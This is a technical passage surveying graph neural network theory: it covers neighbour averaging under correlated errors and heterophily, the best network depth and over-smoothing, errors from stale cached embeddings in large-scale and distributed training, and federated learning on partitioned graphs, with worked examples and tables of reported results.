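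When neighbours' errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), they largely cancel, and averaging 16 neighbours leaves a variance of $0.06\sigma^2$. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, averaging 16 neighbours leaves $0.34\sigma^2$, more than five times as much. Adding more neighbours hardly helps, since even 1,000 leave $0.30\sigma^2$. The variance for $d$ neighbours is $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/d]$, and only the $(1-\rho)/d$ term shrinks as $d$ grows.

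Errors are correlated when they have a common cause. If 16 temperature sensors come from one badly calibrated batch, their average still contains the batch's offset. The same happens when one pretrained model computes every node's features and makes similar mistakes on similar inputs, or when a fault at one federated client affects all of its nodes.

### What the neighbours' classes do to the signal

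Let the two classes have average features of $m$ and $-m$, and let a share $h$ of a node's neighbours belong to its own class. The neighbours' average is then $(2h-1)m$ before noise, so replacing the node's feature with that average multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

$$\frac{(2h-1)^2}{\rho + (1-\rho)/d}$$

For 16 neighbours, the factors are:

| Neighbours in the same class | Independent errors | Correlation 0.3 |
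|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 5.8 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When a quarter of a node's neighbours belong to the other class, averaging quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio if the errors are independent, but lowers it by about a quarter if the errors have a correlation of 0.3.

A node usually keeps some of its own feature. Hevapathige, Wijesinghe and Zehmakan (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Depth*, analyse a node that averages itself with $d^+$ neighbours of its own class and $d^-$ of the other, all with independent errors. The gap between the classes changes by the factor

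$$a = \frac{1 + d^+ - d^-}{d + 1}$$

and the noise variance falls by a factor of $d+1$, so the ratio changes by $a^2(d+1)$. Averaging helps a node when this number exceeds 1.

On the star, the hub has two leaves from each class, so $a = 1/5$ and the ratio falls to a fifth. For any evenly split neighbourhood the factor is $1/(d+1)$, so extra neighbours lower the ratio further. Neighbours that all belong to the other class are less of a problem when there are many of them. With one such neighbour the signal cancels completely and with two the ratio falls to a third, but with three it stays the same and with 16 it rises 13-fold. The average then mostly reflects the opposite class, and a classifier can learn to reverse its rule. This works only if most nodes have similar neighbourhoods, because a reversed rule misclassifies nodes whose neighbours share their class.

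In a synthetic graph with strong heterophily, a GCN's accuracy improved when Hevapathige and colleagues let nodes with one or two neighbours skip the averaging. Letting high-degree nodes skip it reduced accuracy, as the formula predicts. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks from a Geometric Perspective of Node Features* that, with high probability, a node with many neighbours ends up close to the mixture of its neighbours' class centres. Under heterophily that point may be far from the node's own class centre, so a GCN can do worse than a network that ignores the edges.

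The formula for $a$ covers two classes with normally distributed noise of equal variance, equal averaging weights, and no learned weights or activation function. Hevapathige and colleagues extend it to $n$ layers by raising $a^2(d+1)$ to the power $n$, which requires the errors to stay independent from layer to layer. This assumption fails quickly in a finite graph. With 16 neighbours per node, three layers would cut the noise variance to $\sigma^2/4{,}913$ under this assumption, but in a graph of 1,000 nodes no average of independent errors can have a variance below $\sigma^2/1{,}000$. Hevapathige and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a version with correction factors for correlated features and over-smoothing.

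### The best depth on a graph with two communities

Most theory on depth uses the contextual stochastic block model, which generates random graphs with known classes. In its simplest form, it splits $N$ nodes into two equal classes and links each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ otherwise. Each node's feature is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, use this model with $p > q$ to separate two effects of mean aggregation. Mixing draws the two classes together, and after $n$ layers the gap between their averages is

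$$\left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^n$$

times the original gap. Denoising draws nodes of the same class together. At first it is fast, because each layer brings in many nodes whose errors are new to the average. Once a node has received messages from the whole graph there are no new errors to average, and the variance cannot fall below $\sigma^2/N$. Mixing continues regardless.

In an example graph of 10,000 nodes, each node has 20 neighbours and 80% of them share its class, so each layer multiplies the gap between the class averages by 0.6. The class averages start at 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 4. For simplicity, we assume that every layer reaches only new nodes until the average covers the whole graph.

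| Layers | Squared class signal | Noise variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0005 | 93 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.0004 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 15 |

The best depth is three layers. Each further layer removes more signal than noise, but the features remain better than the raw ones until the tenth layer. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of over-smoothing. A network can be deeper than its best depth, or so deep that it does worse than it would with no averaging.

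The number of layers needed to reach the whole graph is roughly $\log N / \log(Np)$. Since they assume that $Np$ grows faster than $\log N$, the best depth is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log N}{\log \log N}$$

For a million nodes they put this at about 8, the value with base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms give 5.3. The formula describes how slowly the best depth can grow with graph size, but it leaves open a constant factor that affects the actual number.

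They also analyse networks that add the initial features back in at every layer. This slows both mixing and denoising, so such networks still do best when shallow, and on large graphs or graphs with strong communities they can do worse than plain averaging. In their experiments, deep networks with trained weights deteriorated more than the theory predicts, which they attribute to the difficulty of training them.

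These results assume a linear network, mean aggregation without self-loops, and errors that are independent between nodes. If the errors were correlated with coefficient $\rho$, the noise variance would stop falling near $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2/N$. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 would leave a variance of at least 0.04 and reduce the best depth from three layers to two.

### Noise in the graph itself

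The table also treats every node as if exactly 16 of its 20 neighbours shared its class. In a random graph the number varies, typically between 14 and 18, so two nodes of the same class receive different averages even when the features contain no noise. Vinas and Amini (2024) call this graph noise in *Sharp Bounds for Poly-GNNs and the Effect of Graph Noise*, to distinguish it from the noise in the nodes' initial features.

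In the example, graph noise has a variance of 0.032 after one layer, compared with 0.2 for feature noise. After two layers the variances are 0.013 and 0.01, and graph noise dominates from then on. The gains in the table are large because they leave out graph noise. Counting both kinds of noise lowers the ratio to 1.6 after one layer, 5.6 after two and 8.8 after three. On a graph large enough that layers always reach new nodes, the ratio levels off at about 9.7 because the class signal and the graph noise shrink at the same rate.

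Vinas and Amini prove a general version for networks that compute $A^kXW$, meaning $k$ rounds of sum aggregation followed by one set of learned weights. Let $\nu$ be the number of nodes times the largest link probability, which is roughly the average degree. The distance between class averages grows as $\nu^k$ and the noise as $\nu^{k-1/2}$, so their ratio grows as $\sqrt{\nu}$ for every $k \ge 1$. In a sufficiently large graph, extra rounds therefore do not change how fast the classes separate as nodes gain neighbours.

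Networks of different depths can have ratios that grow at the same rate but differ in size. In the example, three layers give more than five times the ratio of one, because one layer leaves most of the feature noise in place. Depth can also shrink the constant in front of $\sqrt{\nu}$, exponentially in the worst case. The theorem establishes that one layer captures the benefit of having more neighbours, but not whether a particular graph would gain from a second layer.

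The theorem requires classes of similar size, degrees that grow at least as fast as $\log N$, independent feature noise, and class averages that stay distinct after $k$ rounds. Its lower bound on the ratio holds with high probability, but the matching upper bound holds only with a probability that stays above some positive constant. Vinas and Amini also correct a claim by Wu and colleagues that the features remain normally distributed after aggregation. Summing over a random set of neighbours gives a mixture of normal distributions, so error rates computed from a single normal curve are approximations.

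Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, reach a more favourable view of depth. They study the same kind of random graph, but with about as many features as nodes, and predict the test accuracy of a linear network with a single trained layer of weights. As the link between edges and classes gets stronger, the error vanishes more slowly with one round of aggregation than with the best possible method, but two rounds achieve the best rate. More rounds keep improving accuracy if residual connections grow stronger with depth, and the limit of infinitely many rounds comes close to the best possible accuracy when the network treats edges as undirected. Without well-tuned residual connections, the same network over-smooths. These calculations are for very large synthetic graphs, so they show that depth can help under favourable conditions, but not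 how often real graphs meet those conditions.

### Signal, noise and global sensitivities

Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025), in *Limits of message passing for node classification*, bring correlated errors and mixed neighbourhoods into one formula. They write each feature as the sum of a class average, a global shift that is the same at every node, and independent noise at each node. If the shift and the noise together have variance $\sigma^2$, and the shift accounts for a share $\rho$ of it, then any two nodes' errors have correlation $\rho$. (In the paper, $\rho$ stands for the share of independent noise, which is $1-\rho$ here.)

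In a linear network, a node's output is a weighted sum of the input features, with weight $a_j$ on node $j$. Three sensitivities follow from the weights:

- The noise sensitivity is $N = \sum_j a_j^2$, because independent errors add up by their squares.
- The global sensitivity is $T = (\sum_j a_j)^2$, because a common error adds up directly.
- The signal sensitivity $S$ is the sum of the weights within each class, squared and then added over the classes.

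Message passing improves the signal-to-noise ratio exactly when

$$S > (1-\rho)\,N + \rho\,T$$

A network without messages has $S = N = T$ and leaves the ratio unchanged. Averaging $d$ neighbours gives $N = 1/d$ and $T = 1$, so the right-hand side becomes $\rho + (1-\rho)/d$, the formula for correlated errors. The condition does not include the size of the class signal, so that size affects how well the network classifies but not whether averaging helps.

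On the star under symmetric normalisation, the hub gives each leaf a weight of 1/2, so $N = 1$ and $T = 4$. If all four leaves belong to one class, $S = 4$ and the condition holds for every $\rho$ below 1. With two leaves from each class, $S = 2$ and the condition holds only for $\rho$ below 1/3.

In that last case, with two leaves from each class, the hub receives the same expected value whichever class it belongs to, so its new feature cannot reveal its class even when the condition holds. $S$ measures how strongly a node's features respond to the class averages, not how far apart the two classes end up. The factor $a$ used by Hevapathige and colleagues measures the gap between classes, but it ignores correlated errors.

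For a linear network with symmetric normalisation and $\ell$ layers, the average of $S$ over all nodes depends on the weights and on how often walks of length $2\ell$ connect nodes of the same class, which Rubin and colleagues call higher-order homophily. The length is $2\ell$ because two walks of length $\ell$ that end at the same node join into one walk between their starting points. Higher-order homophily can be high even when few edges connect nodes of the same class. For example, if each class links only to one other class, every second step returns to the starting class. Rubin and colleagues prove that the best graphs consist of separate clusters, each containing either a single class or two classes linked only to each other.

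Bottlenecks lower the score in two ways. In underreaching, same-class nodes are more than $\ell$ edges away, so their signal never arrives. In oversquashing, they are within reach but connected by too few paths, so their signal arrives with little weight. A bottleneck does the most damage where messages from different classes meet. If a node's only two neighbours belong to different classes, averaging gives $S = N = 1/2$ and $T = 1$, and the condition fails for every $\rho$. If both belong to the same class, $S = 1$ and the condition holds for every $\rho$ below 1.

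The condition is exact for linear networks. For nonlinear networks it is an approximation that works best when the features are close to zero, and it assumes that all feature columns are independent with equal variances. In tests, it correctly predicted whether a GCN would improve on a network without message passing at 80% to 90% of nodes. Across real datasets, the predicted ratio rose with the GCN's accuracy, except on Chameleon and Squirrel, which contain duplicate nodes that make accuracy hard to interpret.

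### Does averaging still help when the features are good?

Better input features leave less noise for averaging to remove, but the differences between neighbours remain. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* for graphs whose nodes have both text and images, such as products in an online shop. A pretrained model turns the text and images into features with noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Each node keeps a share $\alpha$ of its own feature and takes the remaining $1-\alpha$ from its neighbours' average. That average contains a fraction $\beta$ of the node's own signal, plus neighbourhood noise of variance $\sigma_{\mathcal{N}}^2$.

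After one round, the signal is $r = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta$ times its original size, and the noise variance is $\alpha^2\sigma_\epsilon^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\sigma_{\mathcal{N}}^2$. Comparing the ratios before and after shows that averaging lowers the ratio exactly when $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is below

$$\tau(\beta) = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{r^2 - \alpha^2}\;\sigma_{\mathcal{N}}^2$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, $r$ is 0.9, so averaging lowers the signal-to-noise ratio when the variance of the features' own noise is below $0.25/(0.81 - 0.25)$, or about 0.45, times the neighbourhood noise variance. If it is 0.2 times the neighbourhood noise variance, averaging cuts the ratio by 46%, and if the two variances are equal, averaging raises the ratio by 62%.

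Yan and colleagues describe the loss as structurally inevitable under mean aggregation, but the theorem holds $\alpha$ fixed. The threshold approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so a network with an adjustable $\alpha$ can benefit from its neighbours at any noise level, provided $\beta$ is positive. The ratio that fell by 46% rises by 12% when the same features are averaged with $\alpha = 0.9$. In a GCN-style average, the node's degree sets $\alpha$. A node with 16 neighbours gets an $\alpha$ of 1/17, which raises the threshold to 1.35 times the neighbourhood noise.

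The proof also assumes that the node's signal, its own noise and the neighbourhood noise are independent, which fails when they share a cause. Suppose all the noise comes from the pretrained model, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.8$ and 16 neighbours. Averaging then triples the signal-to-noise ratio if the errors are independent, but multiplies it by only 1.7 if their correlation is 0.3. The formula also treats $\sigma_{\mathcal{N}}^2$ as unrelated to feature quality, although a better pretrained model gives the neighbours cleaner features.

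To test the prediction, Yan and colleagues added random noise of varying strength to the pretrained features. They compared a plain network, which processes each node alone, with MMGCN, a graph network that passes messages separately for text and images. MMGCN did better when the noise was strong, and the plain network overtook it as the noise fell. This supports the claim that a crossover exists, but not the formula for where it occurs, because they did not compare the crossover with a computed value of $\tau$.

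They also compared trained models on two sets of input features, a weaker set from the older models CLIP and RoBERTa and a stronger set from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Unlike the GCN, GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'.

| Dataset | Features | Plain network | GCN | MMGCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | weak | 51.3 | 54.4 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
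| Movies | strong | 57.5 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| Grocery | weak | 80.6 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Grocery | strong | 86.5 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Toys | weak | 76.7 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
| Toys | strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| Reddit-M | weak | 83.2 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Reddit-M | strong | 84.8 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 87.2 |

The GCN beats the plain network on three of the four datasets with weak features but on none with strong features, where the two are practically tied on Toys. Better features raised the GCN's accuracy by one to two points on every dataset, but they raised the plain network's by up to six. On Reddit-M, the GCN is about five points behind with either set of features, so there is no crossover.

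GraphSAGE does better than the GCN in every row, and where it loses to the plain network, the gap is at most 0.6 points. Yan and colleagues propose a design that averages predictions made from each node's own features alone with the predictions of a small graph network. With strong features, it beat the plain network on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 3.9 points, so the neighbours still held useful information that the GCN lost by mixing it into the node's own features.

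## How do outdated neighbour features add up across layers?

When training on a large graph, it is often impractical to compute every neighbour's features from the current weights, because the number of nodes behind one prediction multiplies with each layer. If every node has 20 neighbours, a prediction depends on up to 20 other nodes with one layer, 420 with two and 8,420 with three. Many training methods therefore use stale embeddings, saved earlier in training, for most of these nodes. These embeddings add a new error at every layer after the first, and they become more outdated with each weight update.

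### From mini-batch to stored copy

*GNNAutoScale* (Fey, Lenssen and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method of this kind, called GAS. It works on one mini-batch at a time. A mini-batch is the group of nodes whose predictions determine one weight update.

1. A clustering program splits the graph into groups with many edges inside them and few between them. One or more groups form a mini-batch.
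2. The network computes the first layer for the nodes in the batch. It needs only the neighbours' original input features, so this layer is exact.
3. At each later layer, neighbours inside the batch contribute fresh features, and neighbours outside it contribute stored copies.
4. The new features of the batch's nodes overwrite their old copies.
5. The training program compares the predictions with the labels, updates the weights and moves on to the next batch.

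Each copy gets one refresh per epoch, which is a full pass through all the batches. GAS cut the memory needed to train the deepest GCN that Fey and colleagues measured from 41.1 GB, when it trained on the whole graph at once, to 0.82 GB. They measured this on ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with links between those that customers buy together.

If the weights stopped changing, one epoch would correct every first-layer copy, the next would correct every second-layer copy, and so on until no errors remained. The error in a stored copy therefore comes entirely from weight updates.

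### The staleness theorem

Fey and colleagues separate two sources of error. The closeness $\delta$ limits how far the features that GAS computes at one layer are from the exact ones. The staleness $\epsilon$ limits how far a stored copy is from what GAS would compute for that node now. If the message function has Lipschitz constant $k_1$, the update function has $k_2$, and a node has $n$ neighbours, then under sum aggregation the error at the next layer is at most

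$$\delta' = k_2\,\delta + k_1k_2\,n\,(\delta + \epsilon)$$

The first term carries forward the error in the node's own features. The second adds up $n$ messages, each of which can be wrong by $\delta + \epsilon$.

Suppose five nodes are all linked to one another, so each has $n = 4$ neighbours. A three-layer network adds each node's value to the sum of its neighbours' values, and both constants are 1. Each batch holds one node, and every stored copy is 0.1 higher than the value GAS would compute now.

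- Layer 1 has no error.
- At layer 2, four copies contribute 0.1 each, which makes 0.4.
- At layer 3, the node's own error is 0.4. Each neighbour's copy is off by the 0.4 from layer 2 plus its own 0.1, and four of these make 2.0. The total is 2.4.

For a network with $L$ layers, Fey and colleagues turn the recursion into a single bound:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \epsilon^{(\ell)}\,(k_1k_2\,n)^{L-\ell}$$

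In this example, the sum is $0.1 \times (16 + 4) = 2.0$, which is less than the actual error because it leaves out the recursion's first term, the error in the node's own features. Including that term raises the growth factor per layer from 4 to $k_2(1 + k_1n) = 5$.

Setting $n$ to a node's own degree can make the bound too low, because its neighbours also pass on errors they have collected from their own neighbours. In the same network on the star, a leaf has one neighbour, so the printed bound with $n = 1$ is 0.2. The leaf's actual error after three layers is 0.6, because the hub has collected errors from four copies. Using the graph's highest degree for $n$ solves this.

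Both formulas assume sum aggregation. Fey and colleagues note that the mean and the maximum have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so $n$ disappears. On the five-node graph, the errors are:

| Layer | After 3 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Own value plus sum of neighbours | 2.4 | about 195,000 |
| Own value plus mean of neighbours | 0.3 | 51 |
| Mean of own value and neighbours | 0.16 | 0.72 |

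In the last row, each layer adds an error of 0.08 without enlarging earlier errors, so $c = 1$ in the formula for accumulating fresh errors. The exponential growth comes from summing over neighbours and from adding a node's own value at full strength. These figures assume that the errors in all the copies have the same direction.

Fey and colleagues extend the bound to gradients by multiplying the output error by a constant. This misses part of the gradient error. Training treats a neighbour's stored features as fixed, so the gradient leaves out how changing the weights would alter them. The gradient could therefore be wrong even if every stored copy were exact and the output error were zero.

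### How much accuracy do stale copies cost?

The number of weight updates between refreshes is about the number of nodes divided by the batch size. *Haste Makes Waste* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2,400 updates on ogbn-products with batches of 1,024 nodes. It also reports that the gap between GAS's final-layer features and those from full-graph computation grew over the epochs on both ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,000 papers.

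Smaller batches make the stored copies of neighbour features older, but they also make gradients noisier. GraphSAGE is a rough control because it samples neighbours and computes their features afresh. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on ogbn-arxiv, split into 40 clusters. REST, Xue and colleagues' method, refreshes the copies more often.

| Clusters per batch | GraphSAGE | GAS | GAS with REST |
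|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 71.7 |
| 10 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
| 20 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 72.4 |

When the number of clusters fell from 20 to 5, GraphSAGE lost 0.6 points and GAS lost 2.1, so stale copies probably explain about 1.5 points of GAS's loss. The comparison is imperfect because GAS used a different network, APPNP, which transforms the features first and then averages them repeatedly, mixing in each node's starting values each time.

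Depth mattered much less than the theorem allows. With 5 clusters per batch, GAS reached 68.2% with one averaging layer, 70.1% with five and 69.4% with ten, while REST reached 71.9%, 72.5% and 72.4%. Xue and colleagues attribute the decline beyond five layers to accumulating staleness, but the gap between the methods was 3.7 points at one layer and 3.0 at ten. APPNP's repeated averaging resembles the last row of the earlier table, where errors add up slowly.

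On small graphs, where full-graph training is possible, Fey and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy directly. Using stored copies without any remedy lowered GCNII's accuracy by 0.5 to 5.8 points on eight datasets. Clustering reduced the number of copies in use, and a penalty or a cap on weight changes kept the rest more up to date. With both remedies, GAS matched full-graph training on all eight datasets.

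Full-graph training runs out of memory on the largest graphs, so it can't serve as a reference there, and estimates depend on comparisons between methods. On ogbn-papers100M, a citation network of 111 million papers, Xue and colleagues used REST to refresh stored features more often, which raised the accuracy of GAS from 64.9% to 67.6%. *VISAGNN* (Xue, 2025) reports only 57.5% for GAS on the same dataset. The two GAS baselines differ by 7.4 points, almost three times the gain from REST, so the accuracy lost to staleness at this scale remains uncertain.

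### Refreshing more often or learning more slowly

Before each weight update, REST runs one or more extra batches through the network only to refresh their copies. These passes need no gradients, so they add little memory. The ordinary batch refreshes copies too, so $F$ extra batches divide the interval between refreshes by $F + 1$, not by $F$ as Xue and colleagues write. Dividing by $F$ would mean that one extra batch changes nothing.

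They compared this with reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. On ogbn-products with 5 of 40 clusters per batch, GAS reached 75.2% in 2,600 seconds.

| Change | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate halved | 79.7 | 1,950 |
| Learning rate divided by five | 79.7 | 2,275 |
| Two extra batches per update | 80.2 | 1,053 |
| Five extra batches per update | 80.5 | 1,204 |

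Xue and colleagues use these results to argue for REST, which is faster and slightly more accurate, but the lower learning rates achieved most of the same gain without any extra refreshes. This fits the idea that staleness depends on how far the weights move between refreshes, although a lower learning rate can also help for unrelated reasons. Similarly, Wan, Li and colleagues (2022) prove a bound on the staleness error in *PipeGCN* that is proportional to the learning rate.

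VISAGNN leaves the copies old but changes how much the network relies on them. It subtracts a penalty from a neighbour's attention score if the neighbour's copy is likely to be stale, and the penalty is larger for high-degree nodes. It estimates staleness with little computation, using the size of the gradient from the last time the node was in a batch. It also penalises changes in the final features between epochs, and adds the staleness estimate to the stored copy. On ogbn-products, removing the attention penalty lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 77.8%, more than removing either of the other two parts.

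In Xue's tests, VISAGNN beat GAS at every batch size, but it was not always less sensitive to staleness. When the batch shrank from 20 clusters to 5, VISAGNN lost 0.5 points on ogbn-arxiv and GAS lost 2.2, but on ogbn-products VISAGNN lost 3.1 and GAS lost 2.5. One reason may be that VISAGNN normalises the attention weights of stored copies among themselves. The penalty can move weight from an older copy to a newer one, but it has no effect if all the copies are equally old and equally connected.

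### Copies on other machines

Stale copies also appear when several machines hold parts of a graph and train on the whole graph at every step. Each machine needs features from neighbours on the others, and Wan and colleagues found that exchanging them took 61% to 86% of training time. Their method uses copies one step old, so the exchange can run during the computation. It matched the accuracy of training with fresh features.

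Longer delays do reduce accuracy. In *SNI-GNN*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small three-layer GCN on eight machines, exchanging features every step, every third step or every fifth step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Every step | Every third | Every fifth | Every fifth, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 93.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| IGB-small | 71.1 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
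| ogbn-products | 71.0 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

Exchanging neighbour features every fifth step cut training time by 43% to 51% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.8 points. The measured gap between old and current features grew with the interval between exchanges. Accuracy fluctuated more during training in a six-layer network than in shallower ones.

The last column shows the results of Yu and colleagues' remedy, in which a processor on each machine's network card predicts a feature's current value by extending the recent trend in its copy. For example, if a feature went from 3 to 4, the prediction would be near 5. This recovered about half of the loss on Reddit and ogbn-products and about a fifth on IGB-small, although the system predicted features for only the 5% to 30% of remote nodes with the most links to the local part of the graph.

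Prediction works if features change steadily. Let $\epsilon$ now be the most that the change per step can vary from one step to the next. Yu and colleagues bound the error after $\Delta t$ steps by $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta t)^2\epsilon$. The exact worst case for a straight-line forecast is slightly larger, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t(\Delta t + 1)\epsilon$, which after four steps is $10\epsilon$ instead of $8\epsilon$. If the features change direction sharply, the forecast can be less accurate than the old copy.

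In *Staleness-Alleviated Distributed GNN Training via Online Dynamic-Embedding Prediction*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a second neural network to make the forecasts. It improved three existing systems in most tests, usually by a percentage point or less. On ogbn-products, for example, it raised the score of Wan and colleagues' method from 79.2% to 80.2%.

### The loop between features and weights

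Stale features distort the gradient, the distorted gradient changes the weights, and the new weights make any cached features that haven't been refreshed even more out of date. A small example shows when this feedback loop dies out and when it grows.

Suppose every node on the star has an input of 1 and multiplies it by a single weight $w$, and the hub then predicts the average of all five values. The correct prediction is 0, so the best weight is 0. Only the hub is in the batch, and the leaves' values come from copies with the value $c$. With half the squared prediction as the loss and a learning rate $\eta$, each update is

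$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{25}\,(w + 4c)$$

Starting from $w = c = 1$, and setting $c$ to the current $w$ at each refresh, gives these weights:

| Learning rate | Updates between refreshes | Weight at first refresh | Weight at second refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 30 | −1.27 | 1.62 |
| 0.25 | 30 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

After the weight passes zero, the four old copies still hold the value 1, so the gradient keeps pushing the weight down. With 30 updates between refreshes, each overshoot is larger than the last. Halving the learning rate stops this growth at the same refresh interval. In measurements on real networks, which have many weights and fresh neighbours inside each batch, old copies usually lower accuracy and slow training rather than cause divergence.

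The convergence proofs for these methods rely on small steps to break the loop. The proof in *Dorylus* (2021) covers copies up to a fixed age limit, and the one in *NeutronOrch* (2023) covers copies up to a limit set by the number of batches. Both use learning rates that shrink as the planned number of updates grows, at most 0.01 for 10,000 updates, so the weights change slowly enough for the gradient errors to fade. *Distributed Graph Neural Network Training with Periodic Stale Representation Synchronization* (Chai, Bai and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gradient error in terms of staleness, depth and the highest degree, and also proves convergence. These theorems guarantee that the gradient approaches zero in a long enough run, but not that the final weights match those from training with fresh features. They are compatible with the accuracy losses in finite runs.

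The loop is strongest early in training, when the weights change most. Yu and colleagues used only fresh features for the first 20 epochs before allowing old ones. As the weights settle, updates get smaller, so the stored features should stay closer to their current values. Xue built this into VISAGNN by dividing the staleness penalty by the epoch number.

Measurements suggest that staleness can still matter late in training. Bai and colleagues found a substantial gap between old and current features throughout training, as did Yu and colleagues, and Xue and colleagues found that the gap grew. With a fixed learning rate, random differences between batches keep the weights moving even near the end, and on a large graph thousands of small updates can occur between refreshes.

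## What happens when clients each hold part of the graph?

Clients training a shared model can disagree about the same node's features for three reasons. A client may not see all of the node's edges, which changes $P$. Its weights drift from the other clients' weights between averaging rounds, which changes $W$. It may also start from different input features, because it uses a different encoder (the pretrained model that turns text or images into numbers) or lacks one type of data. Several papers state that message passing amplifies these disagreements and that averaging the clients' weights amplifies them further. The first claim follows from the algebra only under certain conditions, and few experiments have tested either claim directly.

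### Edges that cross client borders

Suppose client A holds the star's hub and the two leaves at 12, and client B holds the two leaves at 8. Neither client sees the two edges that join the hub to client B's leaves. Under the mean rule with self-loops and a weight of 1, the features change as follows.

| Layers | Whole graph: hub | Leaves on A | Leaves on B | Split graph: hub | Leaves on A | Leaves on B | Size of the error |
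|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 11.33 | 11 | 8 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 11.11 | 11.17 | 8 | 2.57 |
| Limit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.14 | 11.14 | 8 | 3.45 |

The error grows even though the weight is 1, because the missing edges add a new error in every layer. It levels off because each disconnected piece settles at its own degree-weighted average. B's leaves have no neighbours left, so they stay at 8.

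A classifier with a cut-off at 10 does better on the split graph because the border between the clients happens to follow the border between the classes. The split keeps the two classes of leaves 3.14 apart, while the whole graph loses its class signal as layers are added. If the border separated nodes of the same class, it would remove neighbours whose random errors could have cancelled out in the average.

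Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *S2FGL*, measured how such borders affect the reach of labels. Their structure inertia score uses a random walk that returns to its starting node with a probability of 0.15 at each step. For every node, they take the walk's highest probability of ending at any labelled node, and sum these values over all nodes. In a pair of linked nodes with one label, the unlabelled node contributes 0.46, and cutting the link reduces that to zero. The score fell as they divided graphs among more clients. It depends only on the graph and the positions of the labels, so it does not measure how much any network's features changed.

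The loss of accuracy seems modest when dividing the graph among clients cuts few edges. Tan and colleagues divided graphs with an algorithm that keeps densely linked nodes together, which cuts relatively few edges. On six datasets split this way, FedSage+, in which each client trains a generator to invent plausible missing neighbours, beat plain FedAvg by only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. This small gain could mean either that the missing neighbours mattered little or that the invented ones were poor substitutes.

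### Exchanging neighbours' features

Clients can also send one another the missing information. FedGCN, a 2022 method, does this once, before training starts. A GCN's first layer aggregates the input features $X$, and neither $P$ nor $X$ changes during training, so clients can add up their parts of $PX$ once and reuse the sums with any weights. For a second layer, a client also needs the sums for its nodes' direct neighbours, and for a third layer, the sums for the neighbours' neighbours. The sums never become stale, but each extra layer enlarges the exchange as it enlarges the neighbourhood.

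Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks*, restrict the exchange to direct neighbours at any depth. Their motivating case is money laundering, where a payment can travel in a circle through two banks and neither bank sees the whole circle. Their method, CE-FedGNN, works in rounds:

1. Each client takes $K$ training steps on its own mini-batches.
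2. At each step, it updates a running estimate of the features of the sampled nodes, keeping a share $1-\gamma$ of the old estimate and adding a share $\gamma$ of the newly computed value.
3. For a neighbour on another client, it uses the estimate that client last shared.
4. After $K$ steps, the clients send their weights and estimates to the server, which averages the weights and passes on the estimates that other clients need.

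A neighbour's estimate already summarises that neighbour's surroundings, so no client has to fetch nodes further away. The drawback is staleness, which affects each layer as described in the staleness theorem. The running average adds a further delay, even for a client's own nodes. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an estimate needs about 22 updates to reflect 90% of a change in a node's features.

Guo and colleagues prove that $T$ training steps need on the order of $T^{3/4}$ exchanges, while the average squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps would need 1,000 exchanges, or one every ten steps. If 100,000 nodes have neighbours on other clients and each has 256 four-byte features, one exchange of a single layer transfers about 100 megabytes. Over 10,000 steps, exchanging at every step would transfer about a terabyte, and exchanging every ten steps about 100 gigabytes.

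The proof assumes that weights and features are bounded and that each node enters a mini-batch with probability at least $p$. Part of the error bound is proportional to $1/p$, so the estimate for a rarely sampled node may be poor. The bound does not establish how fast a stale estimate's error grows with depth, because its dependence on the number of layers is inside unspecified constants.

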